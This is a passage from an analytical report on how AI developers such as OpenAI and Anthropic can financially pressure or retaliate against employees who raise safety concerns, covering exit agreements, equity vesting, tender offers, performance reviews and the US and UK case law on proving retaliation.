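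Some private companies also reserve the right to buy back vested shares from employees who leave. The employee loses any later growth even if the price is fair, and the plan may define the price in the company's favour. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX, then a private company, could repurchase vested shares within six months of someone's departure and could bar people from tender offers for breaking its written policies.

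#### Lock-up after a listing

Once a company lists, a dismissed employee no longer needs a tender offer to sell her shares, but she usually has to wait until a lock-up ends. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a period after the listing, and it normally applies to former staff too. She may therefore own valuable shares but be unable to sell most of them when she needs money for a legal case.

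### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's staff held units that gave them a share of the company's future profits. When they left, they received exit papers to sign. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. She wrote, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, "can lose all vested equity they earned". The agreement imposed a lifetime ban on criticizing OpenAI and also forbade signatories from acknowledging that it existed.

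The company's onboarding documents made vested units conditional on signing a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Staff saw only when they left that this release included a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. Most people would take "general release" to mean a waiver of legal claims, which many employers ask for.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's exit papers expired after seven days. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports the views of someone who writes employment agreements for a living. This person thought it normal to exchange equity for a non-disparagement clause, and blamed staff who signed without consulting a lawyer, but considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI extended the deadline whenever a departing employee pushed back. Employees who didn't know this would have thought they had only a week to make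 a decision that could involve millions of dollars.

#### Control over sales

OpenAI could also put pressure on departing staff without cancelling their units. It told them that if they did not sign, they would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). They also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". Tender offers were the only practical way to sell units because no public listing was expected soon, so people excluded from them could keep all their units and still be unable to turn them into money.

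The third power was the right to redeem a leaver's interest "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" for cash equal to its fair market value. Former employees worried that OpenAI could set this value at $0, because each time they received units they had to file a tax form that valued the grant at $0. This fear was probably exaggerated, since the form valued the units on the day of the grant, before there was any growth to share, and a court would be unlikely to accept the same figure years later. But few people would want to risk a lawsuit with most of their savings at stake. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

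Former staff who took part in sales often had worse terms. In at least two tender offers, they could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. They also usually sold months later. OpenAI put people who had joined competitors in a third group, outside the official tender.

OpenAI said it separated the groups because the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, and it had previously disclosed financial data and details of unfinished negotiations with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to keep a competitor's employee out of a particular sale, but it does not explain why a former employee who had joined a university should have a lower limit, or why access should depend on a promise not to criticise the company.

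#### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left in April 2024 without signing, and confirmed this on 11 May in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. News outlets later valued the equity at stake at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. If it was worth $1.7 million and made up 85% of his family's net worth, the rest was about $300,000. Refusing to sign did not leave him completely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

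His comment spread widely, and Piper published her article six days later. She has said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The next day Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Altman also said he had not known about the terms and should have. On 22 May Vox published documents that made this harder to believe because, Gizmodo reported, Altman and other senior executives had signed some of them. Mowshowitz points to incorporation papers that Altman signed, which contain the repurchase power, and to exit agreements that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed as late as 29 April 2024. Executives often sign papers without reading every clause, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew. But OpenAI said it had noticed the problem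 in February, and it was still sending out the old terms two months later.

#### What OpenAI changed

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI did not release people whose agreements bound both sides. It also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

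The memo left out the sales. One former employee asked OpenAI in writing whether it would exclude anyone from a tender offer "under any circumstances", and had no answer when CNBC reported on 11 June. Later that month the company changed those rules too. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) lists the new terms:

- current and former staff would have the same sales limit;
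- former staff at competitors would join the official tender offers;
- OpenAI would not enforce any term that forced people to sell back their equity at fair market value, and would revise its documents;
- if people wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy, current staff would come first.

The last term put former staff at a disadvantage. The new document also left unclear whether they could join the "donation rounds" in which OpenAI let employees give vested equity to charity and claim a tax benefit.

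Mowshowitz doubted that the memo of 23 May was legally binding, because nobody had signed a new agreement or given anything in return. He may have been too pessimistic, because a former employee who criticised OpenAI in reliance on its written assurance that her units were safe would have a good argument from promissory estoppel. She would not have to explain away an at-will letter, since she no longer had a job to lose. Her position on tender offers is weaker. OpenAI promised equal treatment if it held a sale, but she has no general right to a sale.

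#### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 whistleblowers wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which drew on the Washington Post's report, they alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and that the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower compensation, the share of a penalty that the SEC can pay people whose information leads to it. One of the whistleblowers told the Post that the contracts signalled that the company did not want its employees talking to regulators.

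OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Removing the terms would not necessarily excuse the company under Rule 21F-17 for having used them. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. Five senators also wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provisions that could penalise staff for raising concerns.

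Anthropic's standard severance agreements also included non-disparagement terms until mid-2024. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said then that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI's account of Anthropic does not mention any threat to vested equity.

### Present terms at the main developers

#### OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had ended its six-month vesting cliff for new employees, partly to let them take risks without fear of losing their jobs before any shares vested. The same reasoning applies to the risk of telling a manager that a launch is unsafe. It also applies to shares that vest after the first six months, which the change did not protect.

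The first large sale under the new tender rules showed how much the exception for current staff could matter. In late 2024 SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from people whose RSUs were more than two years old. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that shares worth $2 billion were eligible, so investors might not buy them all. OpenAI assured every eligible current employee that they could sell $10 million, but assured former employees of only $2 million. If everyone had sold as much as possible, current and former employees could have faced the same two limits that OpenAI had dropped in June.

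OpenAI's next share sale closed in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. While the terms were still under discussion, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that the sale was open to current and former staff with at least two years at the company. About 600 people sold shares, and roughly 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

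The change in the two-year rule matters a great deal to someone the company dismisses early. Under the 2024 rule, the researcher dismissed at month 18 could have joined a sale six months later, when her grant turned two years old. Under a rule that requires two years at the company, she could never join one. The dismissal itself would disqualify her, so the company would not have to single her out.

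In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. The article mentions no length-of-service rule or separate limit for former staff.

Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. The company had not decided when to list, and later reports suggested 2027. Any lock-up terms in the filing are not yet public. Until OpenAI lists, its former staff depend on the company to arrange sales of their shares.

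#### Anthropic

Anthropic used a similar two-year rule in 2025, when it offered to buy shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, current and former staff with two years' service could sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million. The April 2026 tender offer was much larger, at about $4.66 billion. IBTimes UK reports that it went to "selected" shareholders but does not say how they were selected.

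The November listing has made most of this less important for former Anthropic employees, who will eventually be able to sell without the company's help. The lock-up treats them much like current staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the first release covers current and former employees and consultants. Eligible holders can sell up to 10% of their shares from the first trading day and a further 35% after the company publishes its 2026 annual results. Someone with $1.5 million of vested shares could raise $150,000 at once and another $525,000 after those results. Further releases continue until after the second-quarter 2027 results.

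After the first two opportunities to sell, Anthropic will require most employees to use preset trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must then wait 60 days before their first sale. The rule is meant to reduce insider trading. It may also protect an employee who later discovers a danger, because she will have scheduled her sales before she knew about it.

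A researcher dismissed for reporting a serious danger that the company has not disclosed may hold information that would move the share price. Reporting the danger to a manager or a regulator does not make it public, so she could break securities law by selling shares before it comes out. That would also damage her credibility as a witness. She should get legal advice before she sells any shares.

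The listing does not help with unvested awards. At the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested. The other $48.1 billion still depended on conditions such as staying at the company. That would average about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September, but the low average exercise price suggests that much of the value belongs to people who joined early. The filing does not show how it is distributed.

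#### xAI, Google and Meta

*Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (Axios, 2026) notes that SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI developer, before listing. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share. Existing holders could not sell in the offering itself, and most became eligible to sell in stages afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*. Tender offers, and the power to exclude people from them, therefore no longer matter much to xAI's staff.

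SpaceX also moved a vesting date from May to April before its IPO, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). An employee who lost her job in early May would have kept shares that she would have forfeited under the old schedule.

Google and Meta pay staff in publicly traded shares, which usually vest monthly or quarterly for new hires, without a one-year cliff. A dismissed engineer can sell her vested shares through a broker, subject to the rules on inside information, so neither company has the leverage over former staff that OpenAI had in 2024. She would still normally forfeit her unvested shares, which can be worth a large sum at a DeepMind researcher's level of pay.

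### The case for forfeiting unvested shares

Companies argue that unvested shares pay for work that the employee has not yet done. If the researcher leaves after 18 months, someone else will have to do the remaining 30 months of work, and the company will need shares to pay that person. Nobody thinks she should receive a salary for those 30 months. Vesting also gives people a reason to stay until a project is finished, which matters at a company whose competitors would like to hire most of its staff.

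Protecting unvested shares when employees raise concerns could also encourage opportunistic reports. An employee who expected to lose her job at month 18 could raise a concern first to protect $2.5 million in shares.

This is a good argument for forfeiture when an employee resigns or is dismissed for poor work. It is much weaker when the company dismissed her for making a report, because she was willing to do the work and the company stopped her. A party to a contract generally cannot benefit when its own breach causes a condition to fail. The comparison with salary also supports the employee here, since a court that finds the dismissal unlawful can award the salary she would have earned. Requiring her to prove that the report caused the dismissal reduces the risk of abuse, although a company might still pay to settle a weak claim.

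The argument also treats the whole grant as payment for future work, when part of its purpose was to persuade her to leave another job, where she may have had unvested shares. The argument fits refresh grants even less well, because managers usually base them on work the employee has already done.

The company's best remaining argument is that it owes her less because she might not have stayed for all 30 months. If she would probably have left after another year, the dismissal cost her shares worth $1 million at the grant price, or $1.64 million after the 64% rise. Paying her $4.1 million would then leave her better off than if nobody had retaliated.

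### Whether a court would award the shares

American courts can include lost equity in damages, but employees at AI companies can't count on it. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld damages for the appreciation a dismissed manager had missed on his stock options. He had sued under age discrimination law, so his claim to compensation did not depend on the company's promises.

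In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court rejected a stockbroker's claim that state wage laws entitled him to restricted shares that had not vested when he resigned, holding that he had not earned them. The researcher could distinguish her case fairly easily, because she did not choose to leave. But the decision would make it hard for her to claim unvested shares as unpaid wages, so she would need to seek them as damages for retaliation or breach of contract.

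She would have a harder case if she relied only on the company's pledge. The company would argue that it could lawfully have ended her at-will job a month later for some other reason, and that she had agreed to a share plan under which unvested awards lapse when employment ends. The company might also have a term excluding compensation for lost awards. She would answer that the pledge forbade this dismissal and that she would otherwise have kept working. If a judge agreed, the two sides would still argue about how long she would have stayed, which share price to use, and whether to deduct the value of shares granted by her new employer. A competitor's offer of $4 million in new shares could offset most of her claim.

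Statutory remedies may help more. If a court reinstated a covered employee under SB 53 while her case was pending, her shares would presumably start to vest again. That could be worth more than damages several years later, although she would have to work for the people who dismissed her. The double back pay in the federal bill might not include equity. If her salary was $400,000 and she was out of work for 18 months, double pay would come to $1.2 million, less than half of the $2.5 million in shares she had forfeited. To recover more, she would have to persuade the court to treat the shares as pay or other compensation.

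In Britain, a tribunal can award unlimited compensation when an employer dismisses someone for a protected disclosure, including compensation for lost share awards. Employers often write terms into their share plans to exclude such losses. In *Micklefield v SAC Technology* (1990), the High Court upheld such a term against a director who lost his job shortly before he could exercise his options. But he was suing for breach of contract, and a private agreement cannot normally remove a worker's statutory protection for whistleblowing.

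Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published pledge states a remedy for someone who suffers retaliation. OpenAI's 2024 assurances about vested units and tender offers are separate from its Raising Concerns Policy. If OpenAI excluded a former employee in San Francisco from a tender offer because she had criticised the company, she would probably have to rely on those assurances, since OpenAI's pledge might not cover her.

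## Performance reviews, assignments and other decisions left to managers

A company can cost a researcher a lot of money without dismissing her. Her manager can rate her slightly lower than last year, recommend a smaller refresh grant and move her to a project nobody wants, while she keeps her salary and vested shares. OpenAI's pledge is weakest on these decisions because its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management."

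When OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, it said it does not "terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI was answering a complaint about dismissals, so it had no particular reason to mention performance ratings or assignments, but an employee deciding whether to report a concern has to consider those too.

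### How a manager can punish without dismissing

At many large technology companies, a manager proposes a rating for each person on the team and then defends it at a calibration meeting, where managers compare their proposals so that similar work earns a similar rating. The employees being rated don't attend. If a director who received a researcher's safety report remarks that she is hard to work with, her manager may lower her rating to avoid an argument, and the final rating may be the only record. That rating usually affects her bonus, refresh grant and chances of promotion. Promotion normally requires a nomination, so a manager can also block hers by doing nothing, and she may never find out that nobody nominated her.

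Assignments matter nearly as much as ratings. A manager can move a safety researcher who raised a concern from evaluating the next model to documenting the last one, or stop inviting her to meetings about launches. *Know Your Rights*, a guide from OSHA, the federal agency that handles many whistleblower complaints, lists exclusion from important meetings among the subtle kinds of adverse action. Exclusion also cuts the researcher off from information she would need to make another report.

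AI developers can also punish employees by cutting their computing resources, which few other employers can do. Suppose a team lead cuts a researcher's share of the company's chips by three quarters. An experiment that took five days now takes twenty, so over 60 days she finishes three experiments instead of twelve. Her manager then rates her on those three, and he may do so honestly, without knowing why her share fell. If she complains only about the rating, an investigator will find that she did produce less. She needs to complain about the cut in computing resources, and to do so before the review. Cutting off her access to a dataset or an unreleased model could have the same effect.

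An outsider would have trouble telling whether a safety team is short of computing resources as a punishment or for ordinary reasons, since every team at an AI developer wants more chips than it has. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned and said publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* also reported that OpenAI was closing the team that same week, after both its leaders had resigned, and moving its members into other research groups. Transformer reported no allegation that the shortage or the closure was a punishment.

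A reorganisation is even harder to challenge, because it affects many people at once and the company nearly always has a business reason for it. The researcher would have to compare her own move with those of her colleagues. If eight of nine colleagues moved to teams doing similar work and she moved to customer support, the reorganisation doesn't explain her move.

Punishment can also continue after an employee who raised a concern leaves the company. AI safety is a small field, and a hiring manager can message one of her former colleagues. A lukewarm reply, which she will probably never see, may keep her from getting the job.

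### What the two pledges cover

OpenAI defines retaliation mainly by its cause, so a punitive performance rating plainly counts, as does singling out an employee for "negative treatment". But OpenAI's examples do not include pay, bonuses, promotion or references.

The exclusion, which OpenAI added in 2026, applies to a type of decision, whatever its cause. It is also ambiguous, because "honest" might describe only the feedback or the performance management too. If it describes both, the researcher can still complain about a rating, but she has to show that her manager did not believe it. If it describes only the feedback, the company could treat any rating or improvement plan as performance management without examining the reason for it. OpenAI probably didn't intend that, since it would allow almost any punishment that a manager carried out through the review system. But the investigator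 who receives her complaint will have to decide which meaning applies, and AIWI found nothing in the policy about how an employee can appeal.

If a manager writes that an employee who raised a safety concern "escalates too readily and slows down launches", he has marked her down for reporting, even if he sincerely believes it. OpenAI promised that this would not happen.

Anthropic's wording is better for the employee because its examples of retaliation include limiting someone's career growth, so a withheld promotion or a dull assignment can count even if nobody has criticised her work. The examples also include "falsely accusing you of poor performance", so a manager at Anthropic can't defend a bad review just by calling it performance management. OSHA uses almost the same phrase in its advice to employers, and Anthropic may have borrowed it.

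But the word "falsely" creates another difficulty. An employee can disprove a claim that she missed a deadline, but she can hardly disprove a claim that she lacks "judgement" or "collaboration", which are common headings in a review. A manager can also punish her with accurate criticism. If half the team files its experiment reports late and he mentions it only in her review, the criticism is true. She would have to argue that he had limited her career growth because she raised a safety concern.

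### Research on ratings after speaking up

Research on other workplaces suggests that honest but biased ratings are a risk. Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) combined a field study with two experiments. Managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than employees who spoke up in support of them. They also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

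Scott Seibert, Maria Kraimer and Michael Crant surveyed 180 employees and their supervisors for *What Do Proactive People Do?* (2001), with two years between surveys. Employees who spoke up more had made less progress in pay and promotion. This is weaker evidence, because people whose careers have stalled may have more to complain about.

Speaking up doesn't always lower ratings. In two 2008 experiments on how raters judge behaviour at work, Steven Whiting, Philip Podsakoff and Jason Pierce found that offering constructive suggestions improved an employee's rating. The most likely explanation for the difference is that managers like suggestions that help with their plans and dislike objections to the plans themselves. An email saying that a launch breaks the company's own rules is an objection. None of these studies looked at formal reports of danger or at AI developers, so they can't show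 how often raising a concern lowers a safety researcher's rating.

To check whether reporting a concern affects performance ratings, a company's HR analyst could compare the ratings of people who reported concerns under their own names with those of similar colleagues, before and after the report. Each company would have little data, and the analyst would have to keep it confidential. AIWI found no information in OpenAI's policy about monitoring how well the reporting system works, so staff cannot tell whether anyone there makes this comparison.

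### The case for the exclusion

Requiring good faith does not fully address the worry that employees will report concerns to escape bad reviews. Suppose an engineer has done poor work all year and, a month before his December review, reports a safety concern that he sincerely holds. If any bad rating after a report could count as retaliation, his manager might give him an undeserved "meets expectations" to avoid a formal investigation. His colleagues would then have to make up for his poor work for another year, and they would learn that filing a report is a good way to survive a review. Executives would also start to suspect everyone who reported a concern, which would be bad for safety.

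Managers also need to criticise safety work honestly. If a researcher's evaluation contains a mistake, somebody has to tell her, even if she used that evaluation to object to a launch.

The definition already protects the engineer's manager, though, because he acted on a year of poor work and not on the report. US courts reason the same way. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an employer's going ahead with a step it was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. The exclusion therefore adds little protection for an honest manager with good notes. It mostly helps the company when the reason is in dispute, by letting it close the complaint without investigating that reason.

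A narrower sentence could meet the same worry. OpenAI could write, for example, that retaliation does not include feedback or performance management that the employee would have received if she had not raised a concern. Here is how that would work in some difficult cases:

- **The weak engineer.** His manager shows the investigator the criticism he wrote in the spring and summer. The engineer would have had the same rating anyway, so it is not retaliation.
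- **The researcher who "escalates too readily".** She would not have received that criticism without the report, so it is retaliation, however sincere her manager is.
- **The reporter who insults a colleague.** The manager can criticise the insult if he would have done so in an argument about any other subject.
- **The new hire.** She has no earlier ratings, so the investigator has to compare her with other new hires. The answer will often be uncertain.
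- **The weak engineer whose manager kept no notes.** The company may struggle to show that the rating was coming.

In the last case the narrower sentence has a drawback, because an honest but disorganised manager could lose. Even if the engineer loses, his report would start an investigation that takes up people's time. Still, a company that bases large payments on ratings ought to have written reasons for them. The worry about immunity is a good argument for some kind of exclusion, but not for OpenAI's present wording.

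### A rating that falls one level

Suppose the researcher earns $400,000 and her company rates people on a five-level scale. For two years she has received the second-highest rating, "exceeds expectations". In September she sends the email about the unfinished safeguards, and in December her rating falls one level, to "meets expectations". These figures are hypothetical, as is the rule linking ratings to money.

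| | "Exceeds expectations" | "Meets expectations" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $400,000 | $400,000 | None |
| Bonus | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Refresh grant, vesting over four years | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $1,500,000 | $1,080,000 | $420,000 |

She has lost more than a year's salary in bonus and stock, although her salary is the same and her review rates her as doing her job well. If the shares later rose by 64%, the difference in the grant would be worth $656,000. If she left after a year, she would have lost only about $120,000, made up of the bonus and the quarter of the grant difference that would have vested by then. She may also have lost a promotion that required another year at the higher rating.

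The fall doesn't prove anything by itself. Ratings go up and down, and she may have spent the autumn arguing about the launch when she should have been finishing her own work. These records would help an investigator decide:

- her earlier ratings, and any criticism her manager wrote before September;
- the rating her manager first proposed, with its date, and any change at the calibration meeting;
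- the ratings of colleagues at her level, especially those with similar results or similar missed deadlines;
- the names of everyone who influenced the rating, and the date on which each of them learned of her report;
- the comments from her peers, and how her manager chose whom to ask.

Suppose an employee emails a safety concern and is later rated "meets". The report is very probably why she lost a higher rating if her manager had entered "exceeds" in an August draft, three colleagues with similar results kept that rating, the only new criticism is about her "judgement", and the director who spoke against her at the calibration meeting had received her email. The lower rating looks honest if her manager had written in July that she had missed two deadlines and had rated two colleagues "meets" for the same reason, and nobody at the meeting knew of the report. Most real files would contain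 some evidence of each kind, and the answer would often depend on when people learned of the report.

The company holds nearly all the records of managers' decisions about reviews and assignments. In California, section 1198.5 of the Labor Code lets an employee inspect and copy personnel records about her performance. An employee in the UK or the EU can request the personal data her employer holds about her, which may include messages discussing her rating. An employee will not normally see her colleagues' ratings unless she sues. She should ask HR for a copy of each review as soon as she receives it.

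### How much harm the courts require

Courts do not treat every unpleasant act as retaliation. The leading California decision on small harms is the state Supreme Court's *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal USA, Inc.* (2005). Elysa Yanowitz managed perfume sales for L'Oréal in Northern California and the Pacific Northwest. In autumn 1997 an executive, Jack Wiswall, told her to dismiss a saleswoman he did not find attractive enough. Yanowitz kept asking him for a proper reason and never dismissed the woman.

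In April 1998 her supervisor, Richard Roderick, began asking one of her subordinates for complaints about her. He and Wiswall audited her expenses, and Wiswall shouted at her in front of her staff. In July Roderick sent her a long critical memo. At a meeting six days later, Roderick and an HR director questioned her about the memo without reading her written reply, and Roderick imposed a strict travel schedule. Two days later she went on leave for stress, and she never came back. The judges had to interpret the evidence in her favour because the case had not reached trial.

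The judges held that an employer's action must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Treatment likely to impair a reasonable employee's job performance or prospects of promotion meets this standard, but treatment that would only anger or upset her does not. This helps an AI researcher who loses most of her computing resources, because she can show that she completed fewer experiments as a result. A performance rating that cuts her pay by $420,000 should easily meet the standard.

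The court also considered all the acts together, since the law doesn't require an employer to retaliate in "one swift blow". It let Yanowitz rely on events before the one-year filing period because a jury could find that they were part of a continuing course of conduct. A researcher who is dropped from a meeting in March, loses half her computing chips in May and gets a lower performance rating in July can therefore present these as a single course of retaliation, even if she could not have sued over the meeting alone.

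L'Oréal had genuine complaints about Yanowitz. Her reviews had criticised her listening skills for years, and some customers did not want to work with her. But those reviews had also rated her above expectation, and L'Oréal had named her its regional sales manager of the year for 1996. The court thought a jury could find that the company's harsher response after she refused the order was retaliation. So a manager may be sincere and correct about an employee's fault and still retaliate by suddenly punishing them for it. Neither "honest" in OpenAI's policy nor "falsely" in Anthropic's covers this situation well.

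The case also shows why the dates on the records matter, since criticism of an employee helps a company's defense much less if all of it was written after the employee's report. In June 1998 Wiswall warned Roderick that Yanowitz was "writing everything" and asked whether he was too. A week later Roderick wrote three critical memos for Yanowitz's file.

Yanowitz had sued under California's discrimination law, but an appeals court applied the same test to whistleblowers under section 1102.5 in *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005). The school district had moved a principal to a smaller, more successful school at the same pay. The judges accepted that a jury could see this as a setback for an ambitious administrator because the new post was less challenging. An AI researcher whose manager moves her from testing new models to an easier job on an old one could make a similar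 argument.

HR staff can also retaliate by blocking a complaint. In *Bailey v. San Francisco District Attorney's Office* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that effectively taking away an employee's means of reporting harassment may be an adverse action. This could matter at Anthropic, where a retaliation complaint goes to a manager or an HR partner.

Federal law sets a different test. *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Sheila White, the only woman in her department at a Tennessee rail yard, where she mainly drove a forklift. She complained that her supervisor had insulted her in front of male colleagues, and the railway suspended him for ten days. The manager who told her about his suspension also moved her, at the same meeting, from the forklift to ordinary track work, which was dirtier and harder. After she complained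 to the federal authorities, the railway suspended her without pay for insubordination. It later decided that she had not been insubordinate and gave her back pay for the 37 days she had been suspended. A jury awarded her $43,500.

The justices upheld the award, holding that an employer's action is serious enough to count as retaliation if it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from making or supporting a complaint. The railway argued that both sets of duties fell within White's job description, but the court answered that almost every job includes some duties that are worse than others. It also held that the later back pay did not cancel the harm of a month without income. A company that takes away a researcher's project because she raised a safety concern may therefore have retaliated even if it later restores the project.

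The court excluded "petty slights" and minor annoyances, and said that reporting does not make an employee immune from them. It gave the example of a supervisor not inviting an employee to lunch, which is normally trivial, but said that excluding her from a weekly training lunch that helps people advance may be retaliation. By the same reasoning, a researcher who isn't invited to a team dinner has no claim, but one who loses her place in the weekly launch review might.

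The federal test is wider than California's because it covers harm that does not affect the employee's job, including harm outside work. The California Supreme Court rejected a test based on deterrence in *Yanowitz*, partly because it would have protected people more strongly from retaliation than from discrimination itself. A year later the US Supreme Court accepted that difference in federal law. White's claim concerned discrimination, but a federal appeals court used the same test for securities whistleblowers in *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), where the company had revealed a whistleblower's identity to his colleagues. An employee of a listed AI developer who reports shareholder fraud could rely on the federal test. A researcher would have to meet California's test under section 1102.5, and probably under SB 53 too.

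British law has a lower bar. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from "any detriment" because of a protected disclosure, and tribunals ask whether a reasonable worker might feel disadvantaged. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that this protection continues after the job ends. The EU directive lists negative performance assessments, withheld promotions and bad references as forms of retaliation. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin therefore has clear legal protection against a punitive rating, although OpenAI kept the performance-management exclusion in its European terms.

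## Proving retaliation when the company gives another reason

A company that punishes a researcher for a safety email will almost never admit it. It will say that her work had slipped, that it no longer needed her job or that she broke a confidentiality rule, and sometimes that will be true. She may prove that she sent the email and lost her job, and still lose the case because she can't show that the email was the reason. Some legal tests make this harder by leaving nearly all of the burden of proof on her, while others shift much of it to the company.

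### The order of proof

Suppose the company dismisses the researcher with the unfinished safeguards five weeks after her email, saying that she showed test results to a colleague without clearance. Her case has six steps:

1. **Report.** She raised a concern that the law or the pledge protects, with someone it recognises.
2. **Knowledge.** Someone behind the dismissal knew about the report.
3. **Adverse action.** The company did something serious enough to count.
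4. **Causal link.** Some evidence connects the dismissal to the report.
5. **Stated reason.** The company explains why it dismissed her and offers evidence.
6. **Reply.** She shows that the explanation is false, or that it leaves out part of the truth.

Knowledge can be hard to prove because the executive who signs the dismissal may never have heard of the employee's report. In *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004), a California appeals court held that the executive's ignorance is no defence if a supervisor who knew of the report, and wanted to punish the employee, set the dismissal in motion. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), where a manager had invented performance problems and a colleague then dismissed the whistleblower in good faith. If an employee reported anonymously and her manager guessed who she was, she has to prove that he guessed.

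Employees rely heavily on timing to show that they were fired for raising a concern. A gap of five weeks between the two events is suggestive, but in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* the US Supreme Court said that a gap of 20 months suggests no connection at all. Other useful evidence includes a sudden change in how the manager treated the employee, a skipped step in the usual disciplinary process, and colleagues who broke the same rule and kept their jobs.

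That last kind of evidence also helps with the reply, because it works even if the company's reason is true. If four other people showed results to the same colleague and nobody objected, the company has to explain why it objected in her case. Showing that the company lied also helps, but may not be enough. The California Supreme Court noted in *Guz* that an employer might lie to hide an embarrassing but lawful reason, such as an executive's wish to give the job to a friend.

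### The pretext test and the contributing-factor test

The usual test comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a US Supreme Court discrimination case. The employee first offers enough evidence to make retaliation plausible. The company then gives a lawful reason with some evidence for it, but does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true. The employee must then persuade the court that the company's reason is a pretext and that retaliation was the real reason. Under the main federal employment discrimination law, an employee claiming retaliation must show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained.

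California uses a different test, set out in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, for claims under section 1102.5. The employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. "Clear and convincing" means highly probable, a much higher standard than more likely than not.

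The same evidence can therefore produce opposite results. Suppose the jurors are sure that the email played some part, but think there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the test results anyway. If she has to prove that the email made the difference, she loses, because they see only a 40% chance that it did. Under section 1102.6 she wins, because 60% is not "highly probable". These figures are only illustrative, as judges don't give jurors percentages.

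#### Lawson and Murray

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court made clear that the state's more generous test applies. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's home-improvement stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Later that year it dismissed Lawson, who had been missing his sales targets.

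A federal trial judge used the ordinary test and ended the case because Lawson could not show that the sales targets were a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that Lawson did not have to show pretext. An employee can win even if the company had a genuine complaint about him, provided his report also contributed to his firing and the company cannot prove that it would have fired him over the complaint alone.

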